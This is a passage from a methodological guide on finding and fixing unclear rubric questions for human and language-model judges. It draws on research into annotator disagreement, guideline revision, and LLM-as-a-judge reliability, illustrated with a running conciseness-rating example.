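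| Text × judge | Some judges like or dislike particular conversations on every question |
| Remainder | Judges differ about particular conversations on particular questions |

The text, question and text × question components don't measure disagreement, because they are the same for all judges. A large text × judge component suggests that judges differ in taste or knowledge in ways that affect all their answers about a text. In real ratings, it could also come from passing influences, such as the judge's mood while rating a text, which Hashemi and colleagues mention as something a better model could include. The effects of an ambiguous text or a vague question usually appear in the remainder, along with isolated mistakes if the ratings are real.

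The judge × question component is easy to remove by accident. Suppose the judges' average distances from the group's mean are as follows:

| Judge | Naturalness | Redundancy | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Ben | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Carla | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.4 |

Carla is a little strict in general but very strict about conciseness, perhaps because she takes "could have been shorter" literally. If we calculate her severity from the conciseness ratings alone, it is −1.4. Subtracting this from her conciseness ratings removes the whole gap between her and the other judges, but that gap is the best evidence that she reads the question differently.

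That subtraction is right for ranking texts under one question. To find unclear questions, it is better to remove only each judge's overall severity and keep the part specific to the question. Carla's severity on the other two questions is −0.2. Removing each judge's overall severity leaves Carla at −1.2 on conciseness and Ana and Ben at +0.6 each, a spread of 0.72.

Averaging all three questions would also be a mistake, because it would put Carla's severity at −0.6 and make her look generous about naturalness and redundancy, when she is slightly strict about both. With only a few questions, it is safer to leave the one being examined out of the average. The questions should also have scales of the same length.

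A gap that remains after this adjustment is a reason to talk to Carla, but it doesn't prove that she misunderstood the question. She may read it the same way Ana does but have less patience for long replies.

### What the components look like for physicians

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) estimated some of these components from real ratings. HealthBench is a dataset for evaluating how chatbots handle medical conversations. In the part they studied, 186 physicians made 60,896 yes-or-no judgements about whether a chatbot's response met one of 34 criteria. Each case was one response judged on one criterion, usually by two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases.

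Differences between physicians in overall severity explained only 2.4 percent of the variance in the judgements, so adjusting for severity would achieve very little. Seven physicians had unusual records, but leaving out their votes lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points.

Differences between criteria explained 15.8 percent, which only means that some criteria are easier to meet than others. Borgohain and Mariathas describe the remaining 81.8 percent as pattern noise and occasion noise, but their model has no separate term for the case. That share therefore also includes ordinary differences in quality, where physicians agree that one response meets a criterion and another does not.

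We can estimate how much of the 81.8 percent is disagreement. For yes-or-no answers coded as 1 and 0, the variance within a case is half the probability that two physicians give different answers. That probability is about 0.22, so the variance is about 0.11, compared with a total of 0.18. Disagreement accounts for roughly 61 percent of the total, including the 2.4 percent from severity. About 23 percent of the total comes from differences between responses. Severity is still a tiny part of the disagreement, even though disagreement accounts for less than 81.8 percent of the total.

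Borgohain and Mariathas also found that the criterion explained between 3.6 and 6.9 percent of the variance in whether physicians disagreed, depending on the method. Rewriting criteria may still be worthwhile, because these percentages understate how much criteria differ. When only two people judge a case, whether they split is largely a matter of chance, which no criterion can explain. A share of 3.9 percent, their estimate for a simple split-or-no-split measure, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points between criteria. One criterion might divide physicians on 14 percent of cases and another on 31 percent. For choosing which questions to rewrite, each criterion's rate of disagreement is more informative than the share of variance.

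The physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and split on borderline ones. Some of this is unavoidable, since a response can't have an average near one half unless people disagree about it, but a weaker pattern remained when the researchers tried to allow for this. So a clear question can still divide judges when many texts lie near the boundary between two answers. Checking whether the question also divides judges on texts far from any boundary can help show whether its wording is the problem.

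### Testing for missing context

Physicians had separately labelled what was uncertain about many of the users' messages in HealthBench. When a message lacked context or had ambiguous phrasing, the odds that physicians would split were 2.55 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. For example, if they split on 20 percent of the cases with no uncertainty, they would split on about 39 percent of the cases with missing context or ambiguous phrasing. When only the medicine was uncertain, the odds were almost the same as when nothing was. Perhaps physicians know which medical questions are unsettled and agree on how a chatbot should handle them.

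This suggests that a gap in the text explains a split better than a hard subject does. But these gaps explained only about 3 percent of the variance in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas also compared different messages, so their result doesn't show that adding the missing context would have reduced the physicians' disagreement.

Chen and Zhang (2023) tested this in *Judgment Sieve*. They asked people to rate the similarity of 50 word pairs and the toxicity of 50 online comments. Each person marked the range of ratings they would accept instead of choosing one rating. The average width of the ranges measures ambiguity, or how unsure people are individually. Disagreement is how much less the ranges overlap than we would expect by chance, given their widths. The table gives three examples with two people and a scale from 0 to 1.

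| Accepted ranges | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| One accepts 0.1 to 0.3, the other 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Both accept anything from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 |

This resembles the difference between within-judge and between-judge spread, but it comes from the judges themselves, so a wide range shows that the judge, not just the model, is unsure.

Chen and Zhang then tried adding context, such as the comment that a toxic-sounding reply was responding to. They also tried adding new guidelines, which groups of people wrote after discussing items they disagreed about. Context reduced ambiguity by 21 percent for the most ambiguous word pairs and 26 percent for the most ambiguous comments. Guidelines reduced disagreement by 22 percent for the most disputed word pairs and 11 percent for the most disputed comments.

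These results support matching the remedy to the cause, but each covers only five items, the top tenth of 50. Items with extreme scores also tend to be less extreme when measured again, so part of the improvement might have happened without the remedy.

Adding context to every item increased disagreement by 2.1 percent for word pairs and 3.5 percent for comments, perhaps because some people became surer of opposing views. In a simulation, choosing the remedy separately for each item lowered both ambiguity and disagreement on average. But the reduction was not statistically significant when Chen and Zhang included the items that needed no remedy.

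An organisation can use the same idea with a rubric by asking judges to tick every answer they would find acceptable. If Ana ticks 2, 3 and 4 while Carla ticks 1, 2 and 3, they are both unsure, and both would accept a 2 or a 3. Telling them that the user was a beginner may be enough for them to agree. If Ana ticks only 4 and Carla only 1, more context is less likely to help.

### Vague questions and overlapping categories

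Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, developed a way to find two kinds of fault in a rubric before anyone uses it to produce final labels. They applied it to 4,699 sentences from sales documents. Experts had planned to sort the sentences into four categories: promises of better performance, promises of a better user experience, promises of greater safety and compliance, and sentences with no persuasive claim. They had also written three yes-or-no criteria for each persuasive category. Five language models applied all nine criteria to every sentence.

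A criterion is underspecified if the five models often split three to two. Rair and colleagues counted these near-ties only among sentences where at least one model had answered yes. Otherwise, a rarely relevant criterion would look clear because the models would usually agree that it doesn't apply. The rate was 38 percent for "mandatory requirement", the highest of any criterion, and about 23 percent for "financial gain" and "perceived quality". If each model had answered by coin toss, the rate would have been 65 percent, so even the worst criterion was far from random. Rair and colleagues suggest that the models split over the word "mandatory", which could mean required by law, by contract or for the product to work.

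Categories overlap when the same sentence fits several of them. Of the sentences that fitted at least one persuasive category, 45 percent fitted two or more, although the experts wanted only one label per sentence. For example, "This runs 10× faster and feels intuitive" is about both performance and the user's experience. Even with a clearer definition of "performance", two judges can agree on what the sentence means and still choose different labels, because nobody has told them which aspect takes priority.

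Five experts then labelled 389 of the sentences. They split between performance and user experience on 37.5 percent of the relevant sentences, compared with about 15 to 17 percent for the other two pairs of categories. The models had also found the most overlap between these two categories. This match is good evidence that the method found a real problem with the categories. The evidence for the underspecified criteria is weaker, because the experts chose categories and did not answer the nine criteria.

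Two of LLM-Rubric's questions overlap, although judges don't have to choose between questions. One asks about redundancy, including repetition, and the other asks about conciseness. Ben might mark down a repetitive conversation on both, while Ana might count the repetition only under redundancy. If their averages across the two questions are similar but their ratings on each question differ, the overlap is a likely cause.

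Some types of question may be harder to apply than others. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge the reports of three AI research tools against 931 yes-or-no criteria. The two models disagreed on 21.5 percent of judgements overall, but the rate depended on the type of criterion:

| Type of criterion | Judgements | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 30 | 36.7% |
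| Critical analysis, such as assessing limitations | 513 | 27.9% |
| Explanation | 2,061 | 21.1% |
| Listing items | 27 | 14.8% |
| Depth | 84 | 14.3% |

The figure for critical analysis is the most useful because it is based on many judgements and fits a finding from HealthBench. Physicians in HealthBench disagreed slightly more about criteria that contained more value judgements, although this explained only about 1 percent of the variation. The figure for quantities comes from ten criteria, each applied to three tools, so it could easily be due to chance.

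Gemini was also the more generous judge. In 75 percent of the disagreements, it answered yes and Claude answered no. Adjusting for this might shrink some of the differences in these rates across types of criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch, who sorted the criteria by keywords, warn that their analysis doesn't show that rewriting criteria would make the models more reliable.

### Trying a question on test cases

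Dong and colleagues offer a more direct way to test wording. Their measure, called DELTA, scores a rule by how much people disagree about applying it to a set of test cases. Each person answers two questions about each case, whether the rule permits it and whether the rule prohibits it. "Permits" counts as 1, "prohibits" as 0, and "neither" or "both" as 0.5. If x̄ is the average over all the people, the score for the case is:

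4 · x̄ · (1 − x̄)

The rule's score is the average over all cases. If 30 people split evenly over a case, x̄ is 0.5 and the case scores 1, the maximum. If 27 say the rule permits it and three say the rule prohibits it, the case scores 0.36.

A case also scores 1 if everybody says "neither". Dong and colleagues give the example of a student who uses AI to quiz herself, under a rule against using AI for homework. People may agree that the rule doesn't address this, but Dong and colleagues still count it as ambiguity because the rule fails to settle the case. Reporting the two parts of the score separately is better for choosing a repair, because a rule that leaves everyone unsure probably has a gap, while a rule that people confidently apply in opposite ways probably contains a term they understand differently.

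To test a cheaper version with simulated people, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university policies on speech, ranging from precise legal tests to "The university affirms its commitment to truth". For each policy, 30 Americans, split evenly among Republicans, Democrats and independents, judged the same 20 cases from real campus controversies, as did a language model playing 30 different people. The rank correlation between the human and simulated scores was 0.48, much higher than when a language model directly rated how ambiguous each policy was. With only 20 policies, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to about 0.75.

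Dong and colleagues also built a set of policies in which half sounded vague but were easy to apply, and half sounded precise but depended on a contested idea. The simulated version of DELTA correctly ranked all ten easy policies as the least ambiguous. A language model that rated the policies' ambiguity directly put them in nearly the reverse order. The test was designed to expose the weakness of direct ratings, and they did not try to construct policies that would fool DELTA, but the result is still a useful warning for anyone who reviews a rubric by reading it. "In more than half of the assistant utterances, the responses could have been shorter" sounds exact, and the difficulty appears only when judges have to decide whether a particular reply could have been shorter.

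DELTA has several limits as a diagnostic tool. Its scores can be compared only between rules that the same kinds of people applied to the same cases. It doesn't adjust for how strict each person is, so someone who thinks every rule prohibits everything will raise the scores. People's values can also affect their answers, especially on subjects such as campus speech. Dong and colleagues haven't yet tested whether rules with high scores lead to more disputes in practice.

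The method is easy to adapt to a rubric question. Someone could write a dozen short replies, each with one distinct feature, such as a two-sentence introduction, a repeated link or a polite closing line, and ask the judges whether each "could have been shorter". If the judges agree about the repeated link but split over the introduction, the organisation knows that the question needs to be clearer about introductions. Ratings of whole conversations rarely isolate the source of a split this precisely, because several of these features usually occur together.

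### Asking the judges

Test cases can show where judges differ, but an unclear question and a difference in taste can produce the same ratings. The simplest way to tell them apart is to ask each judge what the question means and why they chose their answer. It is best to ask the judges separately, before they see each other's ratings, so that they don't adjust their explanations to match.

Carla's explanation of her 1 might point to any of several causes:

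| What Carla says | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| "I assumed the user already knew how servers work." | Missing context |
| "Every reply has a word I could cut." | Unclear question |
| "Beginners may want the background, but I find it annoying." | Taste |
| "I thought 1 was the best rating." | Mistake |

If the rubric is meant to reflect beginners' needs, Carla's annoyance is also a sign that the question doesn't make this clear. But if it is meant to record each judge's own reaction, her 1 is a correct answer and nothing needs fixing.

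Judges may invent a reason afterwards for a rating they gave on impulse, so it helps to check an explanation against the judge's other ratings. If Carla dislikes background explanations, as she says, she should also give low ratings to other conversations that contain them, and her ratings should be closer to Ana's on conversations without them.

Interviewing a few judges who agreed is also worthwhile. *From Disagreement to Understanding* describes research in which annotators chose the same label while interpreting the text differently. Ben and Carla might both give a conversation a 2, Ben because two of its three replies are padded and Carla because she could cut a word from two of the replies. No disagreement score would show that they read the question differently until they rated a conversation like the one about the server.

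## Rewriting a question for human judges

Before rewording the conciseness question, its owner has to decide whether judges should all apply the owner's reading of "concise" or report their own views. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach prescriptive annotation and the second descriptive annotation. A company needs a prescriptive question if it wants every reply to follow its style guide, and a descriptive one if it wants to know how many customers find the replies tiresome.

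This choice determines how to interpret a disagreement. If the question is prescriptive, Ana's 4 and Carla's 1 can't both be right, so either somebody misapplied the rule or the rule is inadequate. If the question is descriptive, both can be right, and judges may legitimately disagree just as much when it is perfectly clear. A descriptive question can still be faulty. If Ana rates only the chatbot's replies while Carla also counts the user's messages, we can't compare their opinions because they are rating different things.

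Röttger and colleagues warn against leaving the choice open, because the resulting data reflect neither an interpretable range of views nor one view applied consistently. LLM-Rubric's question about the number of exchanges begins "Do you think", which invites an opinion. The wording of its conciseness question doesn't show whether judges should give their own opinion or apply a shared standard. The judges' instructions list that question under "dialogue efficiency", explained as how cost-effective the dialogue is, but don't specify whose costs matter.

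To compare the two approaches, Röttger and colleagues divided 60 people at random into three groups of 20. Each group received different instructions and labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table shows how often two people in a group agreed and also gives Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does.

| Instructions | Agreement | Kappa |
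|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not help. The posts that divided the people who received it did not differ systematically from those that divided the first group, so they were probably applying their personal views too. Adding one sentence to a question may therefore not fix it, although a sentence may be enough for a narrower idea than hate speech. The 0.78 measures only agreement, not how well the guidelines define hate speech.

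Detailed guidelines take a lot of work. Facebook's were 300 pages long when a whistleblower shared them in 2021. The people who write them also decide whose view counts, and Röttger and colleagues warn that these writers may disregard minority views if they don't involve the people who hold them. One advantage of a written rule is that people can see and object to it.

### Finding out how judges read the question

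The next step is a session with the judges. If real ratings have confirmed splits on eight conversations, for example, the reviewer could mix these with four that the model did not flag, without telling the judges which are which. Judges who see only disputed conversations may look for faults in the question. The unflagged conversations also show where the question already works, so the reviewer can avoid making it worse there when rewriting it.

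As when tracing a split, the judges should first write down their readings separately. They should also mark the passages that decided their ratings. The reviewer then lists the competing readings before anyone proposes new wording. Otherwise the discussion can easily become an argument about the first proposal, and some readings may never come up. For the server conversation, the list might look like this:

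- Ana thinks a reply could have been shorter if it contains something the user doesn't need.
- Ben thinks so if it contains something the user didn't ask for.
- Carla thinks so if she can cut a single word.

The owner should choose between these readings, because the owner knows what the ratings are for. A vote among the judges would only show which reading is most popular.

Survey researchers use a similar method called cognitive interviewing, in which they ask people how they arrived at their answers. *Cognitive Interviewing*, a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives sample questions about four parts of answering. The last column has versions adapted to the rubric.

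| Part of answering | Sample question | Version for conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | "What do you think this term means?" | What does "could have been shorter" mean here? |
| Recall | "How did you remember that?" | Which replies did you have in mind? |
| Judgement | "How sure are you about that?" | Would you have accepted a different answer? |
| Response | "How did you pick an answer to that?" | Why did you choose a 2 and not a 3? |

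These studies typically involve 20 to 50 people. Researchers choose them for their relevant qualities or experience, not at random, because the aim is to find problems rather than estimate how common they are. Interviewing a few judges can therefore uncover Carla's reading, but can't establish what share of judges hold it. Researchers compare the interviews as they go, first between individuals and then between groups. An organisation might compare new judges with experienced ones.

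Trying out a question and waiting for complaints is not enough, because people can misread a question without knowing it (Presser, Couper and colleagues, *Methods for Testing and Evaluating Survey Questions*, 2004). Carla would have no reason to ask for help, because "could have been shorter" seems clear to her.

In *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, Conrad and Schober (2000) contrast interviews in which people interpret the questions themselves with interviews in which the interviewer says whatever is necessary to convey the intended meaning. A judge working alone through hundreds of conversations has nobody to ask, so the written question has to include the explanation.

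### Matching the repair to the fault

The table lists six common repairs, with examples from LLM-Rubric's own questions.

| Fault | Repair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judges understand a word differently | Define the term | The redundancy question mentions "overspecification" but doesn't define it |
| The question asks two things | Split it | A 4 for conciseness requires replies to be both concise and of an appropriate length |
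| Neighbouring answers are hard to tell apart | Describe each answer | The satisfaction question has only the numbers 1 to 4 |
| Judges know the rule but disagree about borderline cases | Add boundary examples | Judges may not know whether a polite closing line counts against conciseness |
| The question doesn't fit some texts | Allow "not applicable" | One question asks how many citations support the claims, but the chatbot may have had references and cited none |
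| Judges imagine different readers | Say whose viewpoint to take | The satisfaction question tells judges to imagine they are the user, but the conciseness question doesn't |

The second fault is that none of the answers covers a reply that is too short. Suppose one reply is so short that it's useless. The first three answers only count replies that could have been shorter, and this one couldn't have been. A 4 doesn't fit either, because the reply's length isn't appropriate. Judges who notice this have to decide for themselves which score to give.

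The question should state when "not applicable" is a valid answer, or judges may use it to avoid hard decisions. The answer also shouldn't count as a low score. Hashemi and colleagues excluded "not applicable" cases from their training data.

In the early 1990s, researchers found poorly defined terms in seven questions from national health surveys. When they revised the questions to define the key terms, the estimates changed significantly. Unclear wording can therefore push answers in one direction, rather than only scattering them around the right one. For the same reason, an organisation should not treat ratings from before and after a rewrite as answers to the same question.

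### A rewritten conciseness question

The following rewrite is an untested illustration. It assumes that the owner wants all judges to interpret the question the same way and that most users are beginners.

> **How many of the assistant's replies contain padding?**
>
> Padding is any sentence or longer passage that the user could do without. Assume the user is new to the topic unless the conversation shows that they know more.
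>
> Count an introduction that only restates the user's question, or a list of alternatives when the user asked for one solution.
>
> Do not count single words you could cut, background a beginner needs to follow the instructions, or one polite line at the start or end. Do not count repetition, which has its own question.
>
> 1. Every reply contains padding.
> 2. More than half of the replies contain padding, but not all.
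> 3. At least one reply contains padding, but no more than half.
> 4. No reply contains padding.
>
> Choose "not applicable" if the assistant never tries to answer the user.
>
> **Is any reply too short to be useful?** Answer yes or no.

Under this wording, Carla can no longer count single words. Ben objected to three of the four replies about the server. Suppose two of those contain only background that a beginner needs, while the third also restates the user's question. Then one of the four replies contains padding, so the answer is 3, which none of the judges originally chose. This answer depends on the owner's decision about beginners. If the users were experienced administrators, the background would be padding too, and the same conversation would get a 2.

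An owner who wants personal reactions could instead ask, "How many of the replies were longer than you wanted?"

The longer version has several rules, so the owner needs to know which ones cause disagreement. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators report which guideline they relied on for each text, information that most projects don't record. Judges could tick the rule that decided their answer. If Ana and Carla still disagree and both tick the rule about background, that rule probably needs another example. If they tick different rules, the question may need to state which one takes priority.

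### Evidence on boundary examples and explanations

*In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) tested boundary examples in image labelling. Online workers searched for pictures that would be hard to classify under an instruction such as "Is there a dog in this image?", and gave each a short tag, such as "toy dog". The person who wanted the labels then decided how some of these cases should be labelled. Other workers then labelled images using instructions that included those decisions.

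The experiment covered six tasks and 40 images, with nine workers per image. In each task, the basic instructions did not fully explain what the requester intended. In one, the requester wanted wolves and foxes to count as dogs because the labels would help train a system to avoid animals. Accuracy in the table is the share of labels that matched the requester's intention, so it measures validity and not just agreement.

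| Added to the instructions | Average accuracy, six tasks | Accuracy when wolves count as dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 70.1% |
| Random examples | 78.1% | 66.4% |
| Ambiguous images | 85.8% | 89.5% |
| Tags for ambiguous images | 89.3% | 91.0% |
| Images and tags | 88.6% | 87.0% |

Ambiguous images worked better than random examples in five of the six tasks. Tags alone worked better than images alone in all six, which suggests that a rubric should name the type of case, such as "background that a beginner needs", rather than rely on a sample reply to illustrate it.

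Workers also applied the rulings to related cases. In the wolf task, the instructions ruled out robot dogs but did not mention stuffed toys, yet accuracy on stuffed toys rose from 22 percent to between 89 and 100 percent. A rubric therefore doesn't need an example for every case. Wolves and foxes were harder, with accuracy of 74 percent at best, perhaps because some workers couldn't tell them from dogs.

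An organisation may see smaller gains than these. Pradhan and colleagues acted as the requester themselves, and they had used the same kind of search to find ambiguous images for the test. Deciding whether a statue counts as a dog is also easier than deciding whether a paragraph counts as padding.

The researchers also learned from the workers' examples. One worker submitted a Chihuahua with the tag "toy dog", a name for small breeds that the researchers hadn't known. Another submitted a photograph of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers recognised the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter. Workers who could see earlier submissions produced 14 valid examples out of 15, compared with 9 out of 15 for those who worked independently. It may therefore help to let judges look for boundary cases together after they have recorded their readings separately.

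A question that every judge misreads in the same way will get a low disagreement score, even though it is unclear. In two of the tasks, with random examples in the instructions, the majority of the nine workers was right about fewer than half of the ambiguous images, and in some categories the workers largely agreed on an answer the requester did not want. The owner should therefore also rate the conversations in the session and compare the results with the judges' ratings.

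Asking people to explain their answers is useful only if somebody acts on the explanations. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017), in *Revolt*, argue that screening out poor workers is ineffective when the problem is incomplete instructions. In their system, workers label items, explain their labels when they disagree, and review each other's explanations. Pradhan and colleagues, who describe this work, report that asking for explanations without processing them further did not improve accuracy.

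They also describe an experiment by Drapeau and colleagues in which workers reconsidered their answers after reading an opposing argument. This generally improved accuracy, but spending the same money on additional labels improved it more. Additional labels help when mistakes are random, but if most judges shared Carla's literal reading, hiring more of them would only produce more 1s.

Recent projects still combine a trial round with revised instructions. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten professional annotators label about 50 samples from each of seven datasets. The researchers collected the annotators' questions, gave everyone the same answers and revised the guidelines, aiming to leave only disagreements that reflect the difficulty of the task. In the main round, kappa ranged from 0.39 for a two-way decision about the privacy of disease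 information to 0.84 for sorting billing scenarios into 31 categories. Agreement can therefore remain low after a careful revision, although these figures can't show whether the remaining disagreements reflect only the difficulty of the task.

### When the concept itself is contested

Better instructions sometimes achieve little, as a study of Czech court decisions shows. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, Koref, Held and colleagues (2025) had four law students identify eight types of argument in 272 decisions by the country's two supreme courts. The researchers had refined the guidelines on more than 200 other decisions. For most types, the guidelines included a description, phrases to look for, typical and borderline examples, and a chart to guide the students' choice.

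The table shows a version of Krippendorff's alpha for five of the types in the two parts of the project.

| Type of argument | Part one | Part two |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier court decisions | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Legal scholarship | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| The wording of the law | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| The law's place in the legal system | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Practical consequences | 0.20 | 0.21 |

For the last three, Koref and colleagues had tried repeated revisions, better definitions, merged labels, more examples and flowcharts in pilot studies, but these helped only modestly. Clear mistakes were rare, and most disagreements had good reasons on both sides. They concluded that "the problem seems to lie with the concepts, not the guidelines", because legal theory is too abstract to settle many real cases.

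The students' close agreement about earlier decisions and legal scholarship supports this conclusion, because it makes carelessness an unlikely explanation for their disagreement about the three difficult types. Rarity isn't the cause either, since arguments from scholarship were rarer than any of those three. But an argument about consequences takes more interpretation than a reference to an earlier judgment or a legal commentary, which is easy to see. Some of the disagreement might therefore remain even if legal scholars agreed on how to define the types.

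Koref and colleagues kept the difficult types, had a more senior expert settle each disagreement, and also published every annotator's labels. This gives each case a usable answer without hiding the disagreement, but another expert might have settled some cases differently.

LLM-Rubric's question about naturalness asks how likely an intelligent human would be to produce the chatbot's replies. Judges may have different ideas of how intelligent people talk, and more examples may not reconcile them. The rubric's owner could instead ask about something easier to observe, such as whether the chatbot opens every reply with the same phrase. Judges would probably agree more, but their answers would cover only a small part of naturalness. If the owner cares about the overall impression, it is better to ask for each judge's own view and report how widely the answers vary.

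## Rewriting a question for a model judge

A text is difficult when the language model's answers leave it unclear how a judge such as Ana would rate it. Rewording the question for Ana wouldn't improve those answers, so the first step is to fix the questions given to the model.

To find what is missing, a reviewer can look for pairs of conversations for which the model gave nearly the same answers but Ana gave very different ratings. Suppose the model gives two conversations a 3 for conciseness, while Ana gives one a 4 and the other a 2. Ana should first rate the pair again, in case she was inconsistent. If her ratings hold and only the first user mentions being new to servers, she may be responding to the user's experience, which none of the nine questions covers.

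The right repair depends on why the answers fall short:

| What the reviewer finds | Repair |
|---|---|
| The model reads the question differently from the judges | New wording |
| The answers are right, but no question covers what the judge is responding to | An extra question |
| The answer depends on facts missing from the prompt, such as who the users are | More context |
| The question is clear, but the model applies it badly | A stronger model |

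The organisation can add a question for the model without collecting new ratings from the judges. It can ask the model "Does the user seem new to the topic?" about all the old conversations, then retrain the network on the existing ratings.

### Choosing which question to work on

Hashemi and colleagues measured how well the model's answers matched the judges' ratings on each question. The table shows the correlations for conversations with real users, before and after the calibration network adjusted the answers. The last column shows the error in predicting overall satisfaction without that question, compared with 0.422 when all nine questions were included.

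| Question | Model's own answer | LLM-Rubric | Satisfaction error without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.554 |
| Naturalness | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.463 |
| Whether the references could answer the user | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.471 |
| How many claims have a citation | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.573 |
| Whether the citations support the claims | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.497 |
| Whether the best sources were cited | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.506 |
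| Redundancy | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.424 |
| Conciseness | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.532 |
| Number of exchanges | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.510 |

The model did best on the question of whether claims have citations, which is easy to see in the text. Its answers on redundancy, conciseness and the number of exchanges barely correlated with the judges' ratings. The misnumbered answers described earlier may partly explain the result for the number of exchanges, but not the other two.

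The model's redundancy answers were also off by 1.73 points (RMSE). The judges' redundancy ratings averaged about 3.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so always guessing the average would have been off by only about 0.7. The model was probably much stricter than the judges, or it confused the two ends of the scale. Testing it on one obviously repetitive conversation and one that obviously isn't would help show which.

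Leaving out the model's answers about redundancy hardly changed the error in predicting satisfaction. Redundancy may still matter to the judges, since those answers were nearly unrelated to what the judges thought about it, and better answers might help. The conciseness answers were almost as poor, yet leaving them out raised the error by a quarter, perhaps because they reflected something else about the replies, such as their length, that helps predict satisfaction.

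### Estimating the gain in advance

Hashemi and colleagues propose a test of whether a question is worth improving:

1. Train the network as usual, and measure its error in predicting satisfaction on conversations outside the training data.
2. Replace the model's answers to one question with the judges' real answers. If Ana chose 2 for conciseness, the network receives a probability of 1 for that answer and 0 for the others.
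3. Retrain the network and measure the error again.
4. Repeat this for each question.

Suppose the error falls from 0.42 to 0.36 with real conciseness answers, but only to 0.41 with real redundancy answers. Improving the conciseness question could then help, but even a perfect redundancy question would add little. Hashemi and colleagues only ran this test on all eight questions at once, not on single questions, with the results described earlier.

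The test gives an optimistic estimate because Ana's real answers include her personal reading of each question. A language model that answers once for all judges can't match both her reading and Carla's. The average of the other judges' answers is a more realistic substitute. Hashemi and colleagues tried this with all eight questions on the artificial conversations, correcting for how each judge used the satisfaction scale. The error fell from 0.396 to 0.321 with the average answers, and to 0.237 with the judge's own answers. So answers that a model could in principle give produced roughly half of the possible improvement, or about two-fifths when measured by correlation.

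The test also works only if the question being tested differs from the one whose ratings the network predicts. If the organisation wants to predict conciseness ratings, it can't feed the real ones into the network, but it can still test whether better answers about redundancy would help.

### Checking that the model follows the question

New wording won't help if the model's answers hardly depend on it. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and criteria from HealthBench. They kept the conversation and the chatbot's reply the same but reversed the meaning of the criterion, which should also have reversed the verdict. The verdict reversed for only 16.8 percent of replies from one chatbot and 32.2 percent from another. Another language model wrote the reversed criteria, and although the researchers checked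 them by hand, some may be faulty.

An organisation can run the same check by asking the model, in separate prompts, whether any reply contains padding and whether every reply is free of padding. If the model often answers yes to both, the organisation needs to switch to a stronger model before rewording the question.

A stronger model will probably pass this check more often, but it may not agree better with people. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on scoring student essays and summaries. It measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large gaps more than small ones. When asked for a single overall score, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.44 for essays and 0.17 for summaries, while the smaller GPT-4o mini had 0.46 and 0.33. Both models are now old, but the likely reason still applies.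 A model can understand a text well and still set the boundary between a 2 and a 3 differently from people. This matters less for LLM-Rubric, because its calibration network learns where each judge sets that boundary.

### Examples, context and smaller questions

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) examined how changes to a rubric affect agreement between people and models. According to a summary in *Agreement Without Alignment*, examples, added context and a separate request for each criterion tended to increase agreement, while complexity reduced it. Complexity here covers how many criteria the model must consider at once, how much the score descriptions depend on each other, and how much ambiguity the model has to resolve. LLM-Rubric already puts each question in a separate prompt, but a score of 4 for conciseness still combines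 two conditions.

Useful context can be very short. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) found that, in all six settings tested, models judged a criterion better when the prompt also named the broader quality it belonged to. For the conciseness question, the prompt could add a sentence saying that the rubric measures how efficiently the chatbot helps beginners.

Hong and colleagues turn the whole rubric into a fixed checklist. For each item, the model decides whether a feature is absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence. A program checks that the evidence follows the rules for that item, and a statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored texts converts the answers into a score. With GPT-4o, the checklist reached a kappa of 0.71 for essays, compared with 0.49 for the best of four other methods. The other methods were not adjusted to human scores, which gave the checklist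 an advantage, but Hong and colleagues report that this adjustment alone does not explain the gain. With the two Llama models they tested, the checklist was not the best method for summaries.

To judge conciseness, the model could take one reply at a time and quote every sentence a beginner could do without. A program would then count the replies with at least one quoted sentence. This would be tedious for a person, but it adds little to the cost of using a model. The reviewer could also use the quotations to check whether the model is counting single words, as Carla did, or real padding.

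### Asking experts about the cases that divide models

These changes help only if somebody knows which answers are right. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* tested three ways of getting that knowledge from experts without using much of their time. The task was to label what tutors do in online mathematics lessons, giving each utterance one of 29 labels, such as "giving hint" or "restating", or none. Two education experts wrote a first codebook, which defines the labels, and spent another six months improving it.

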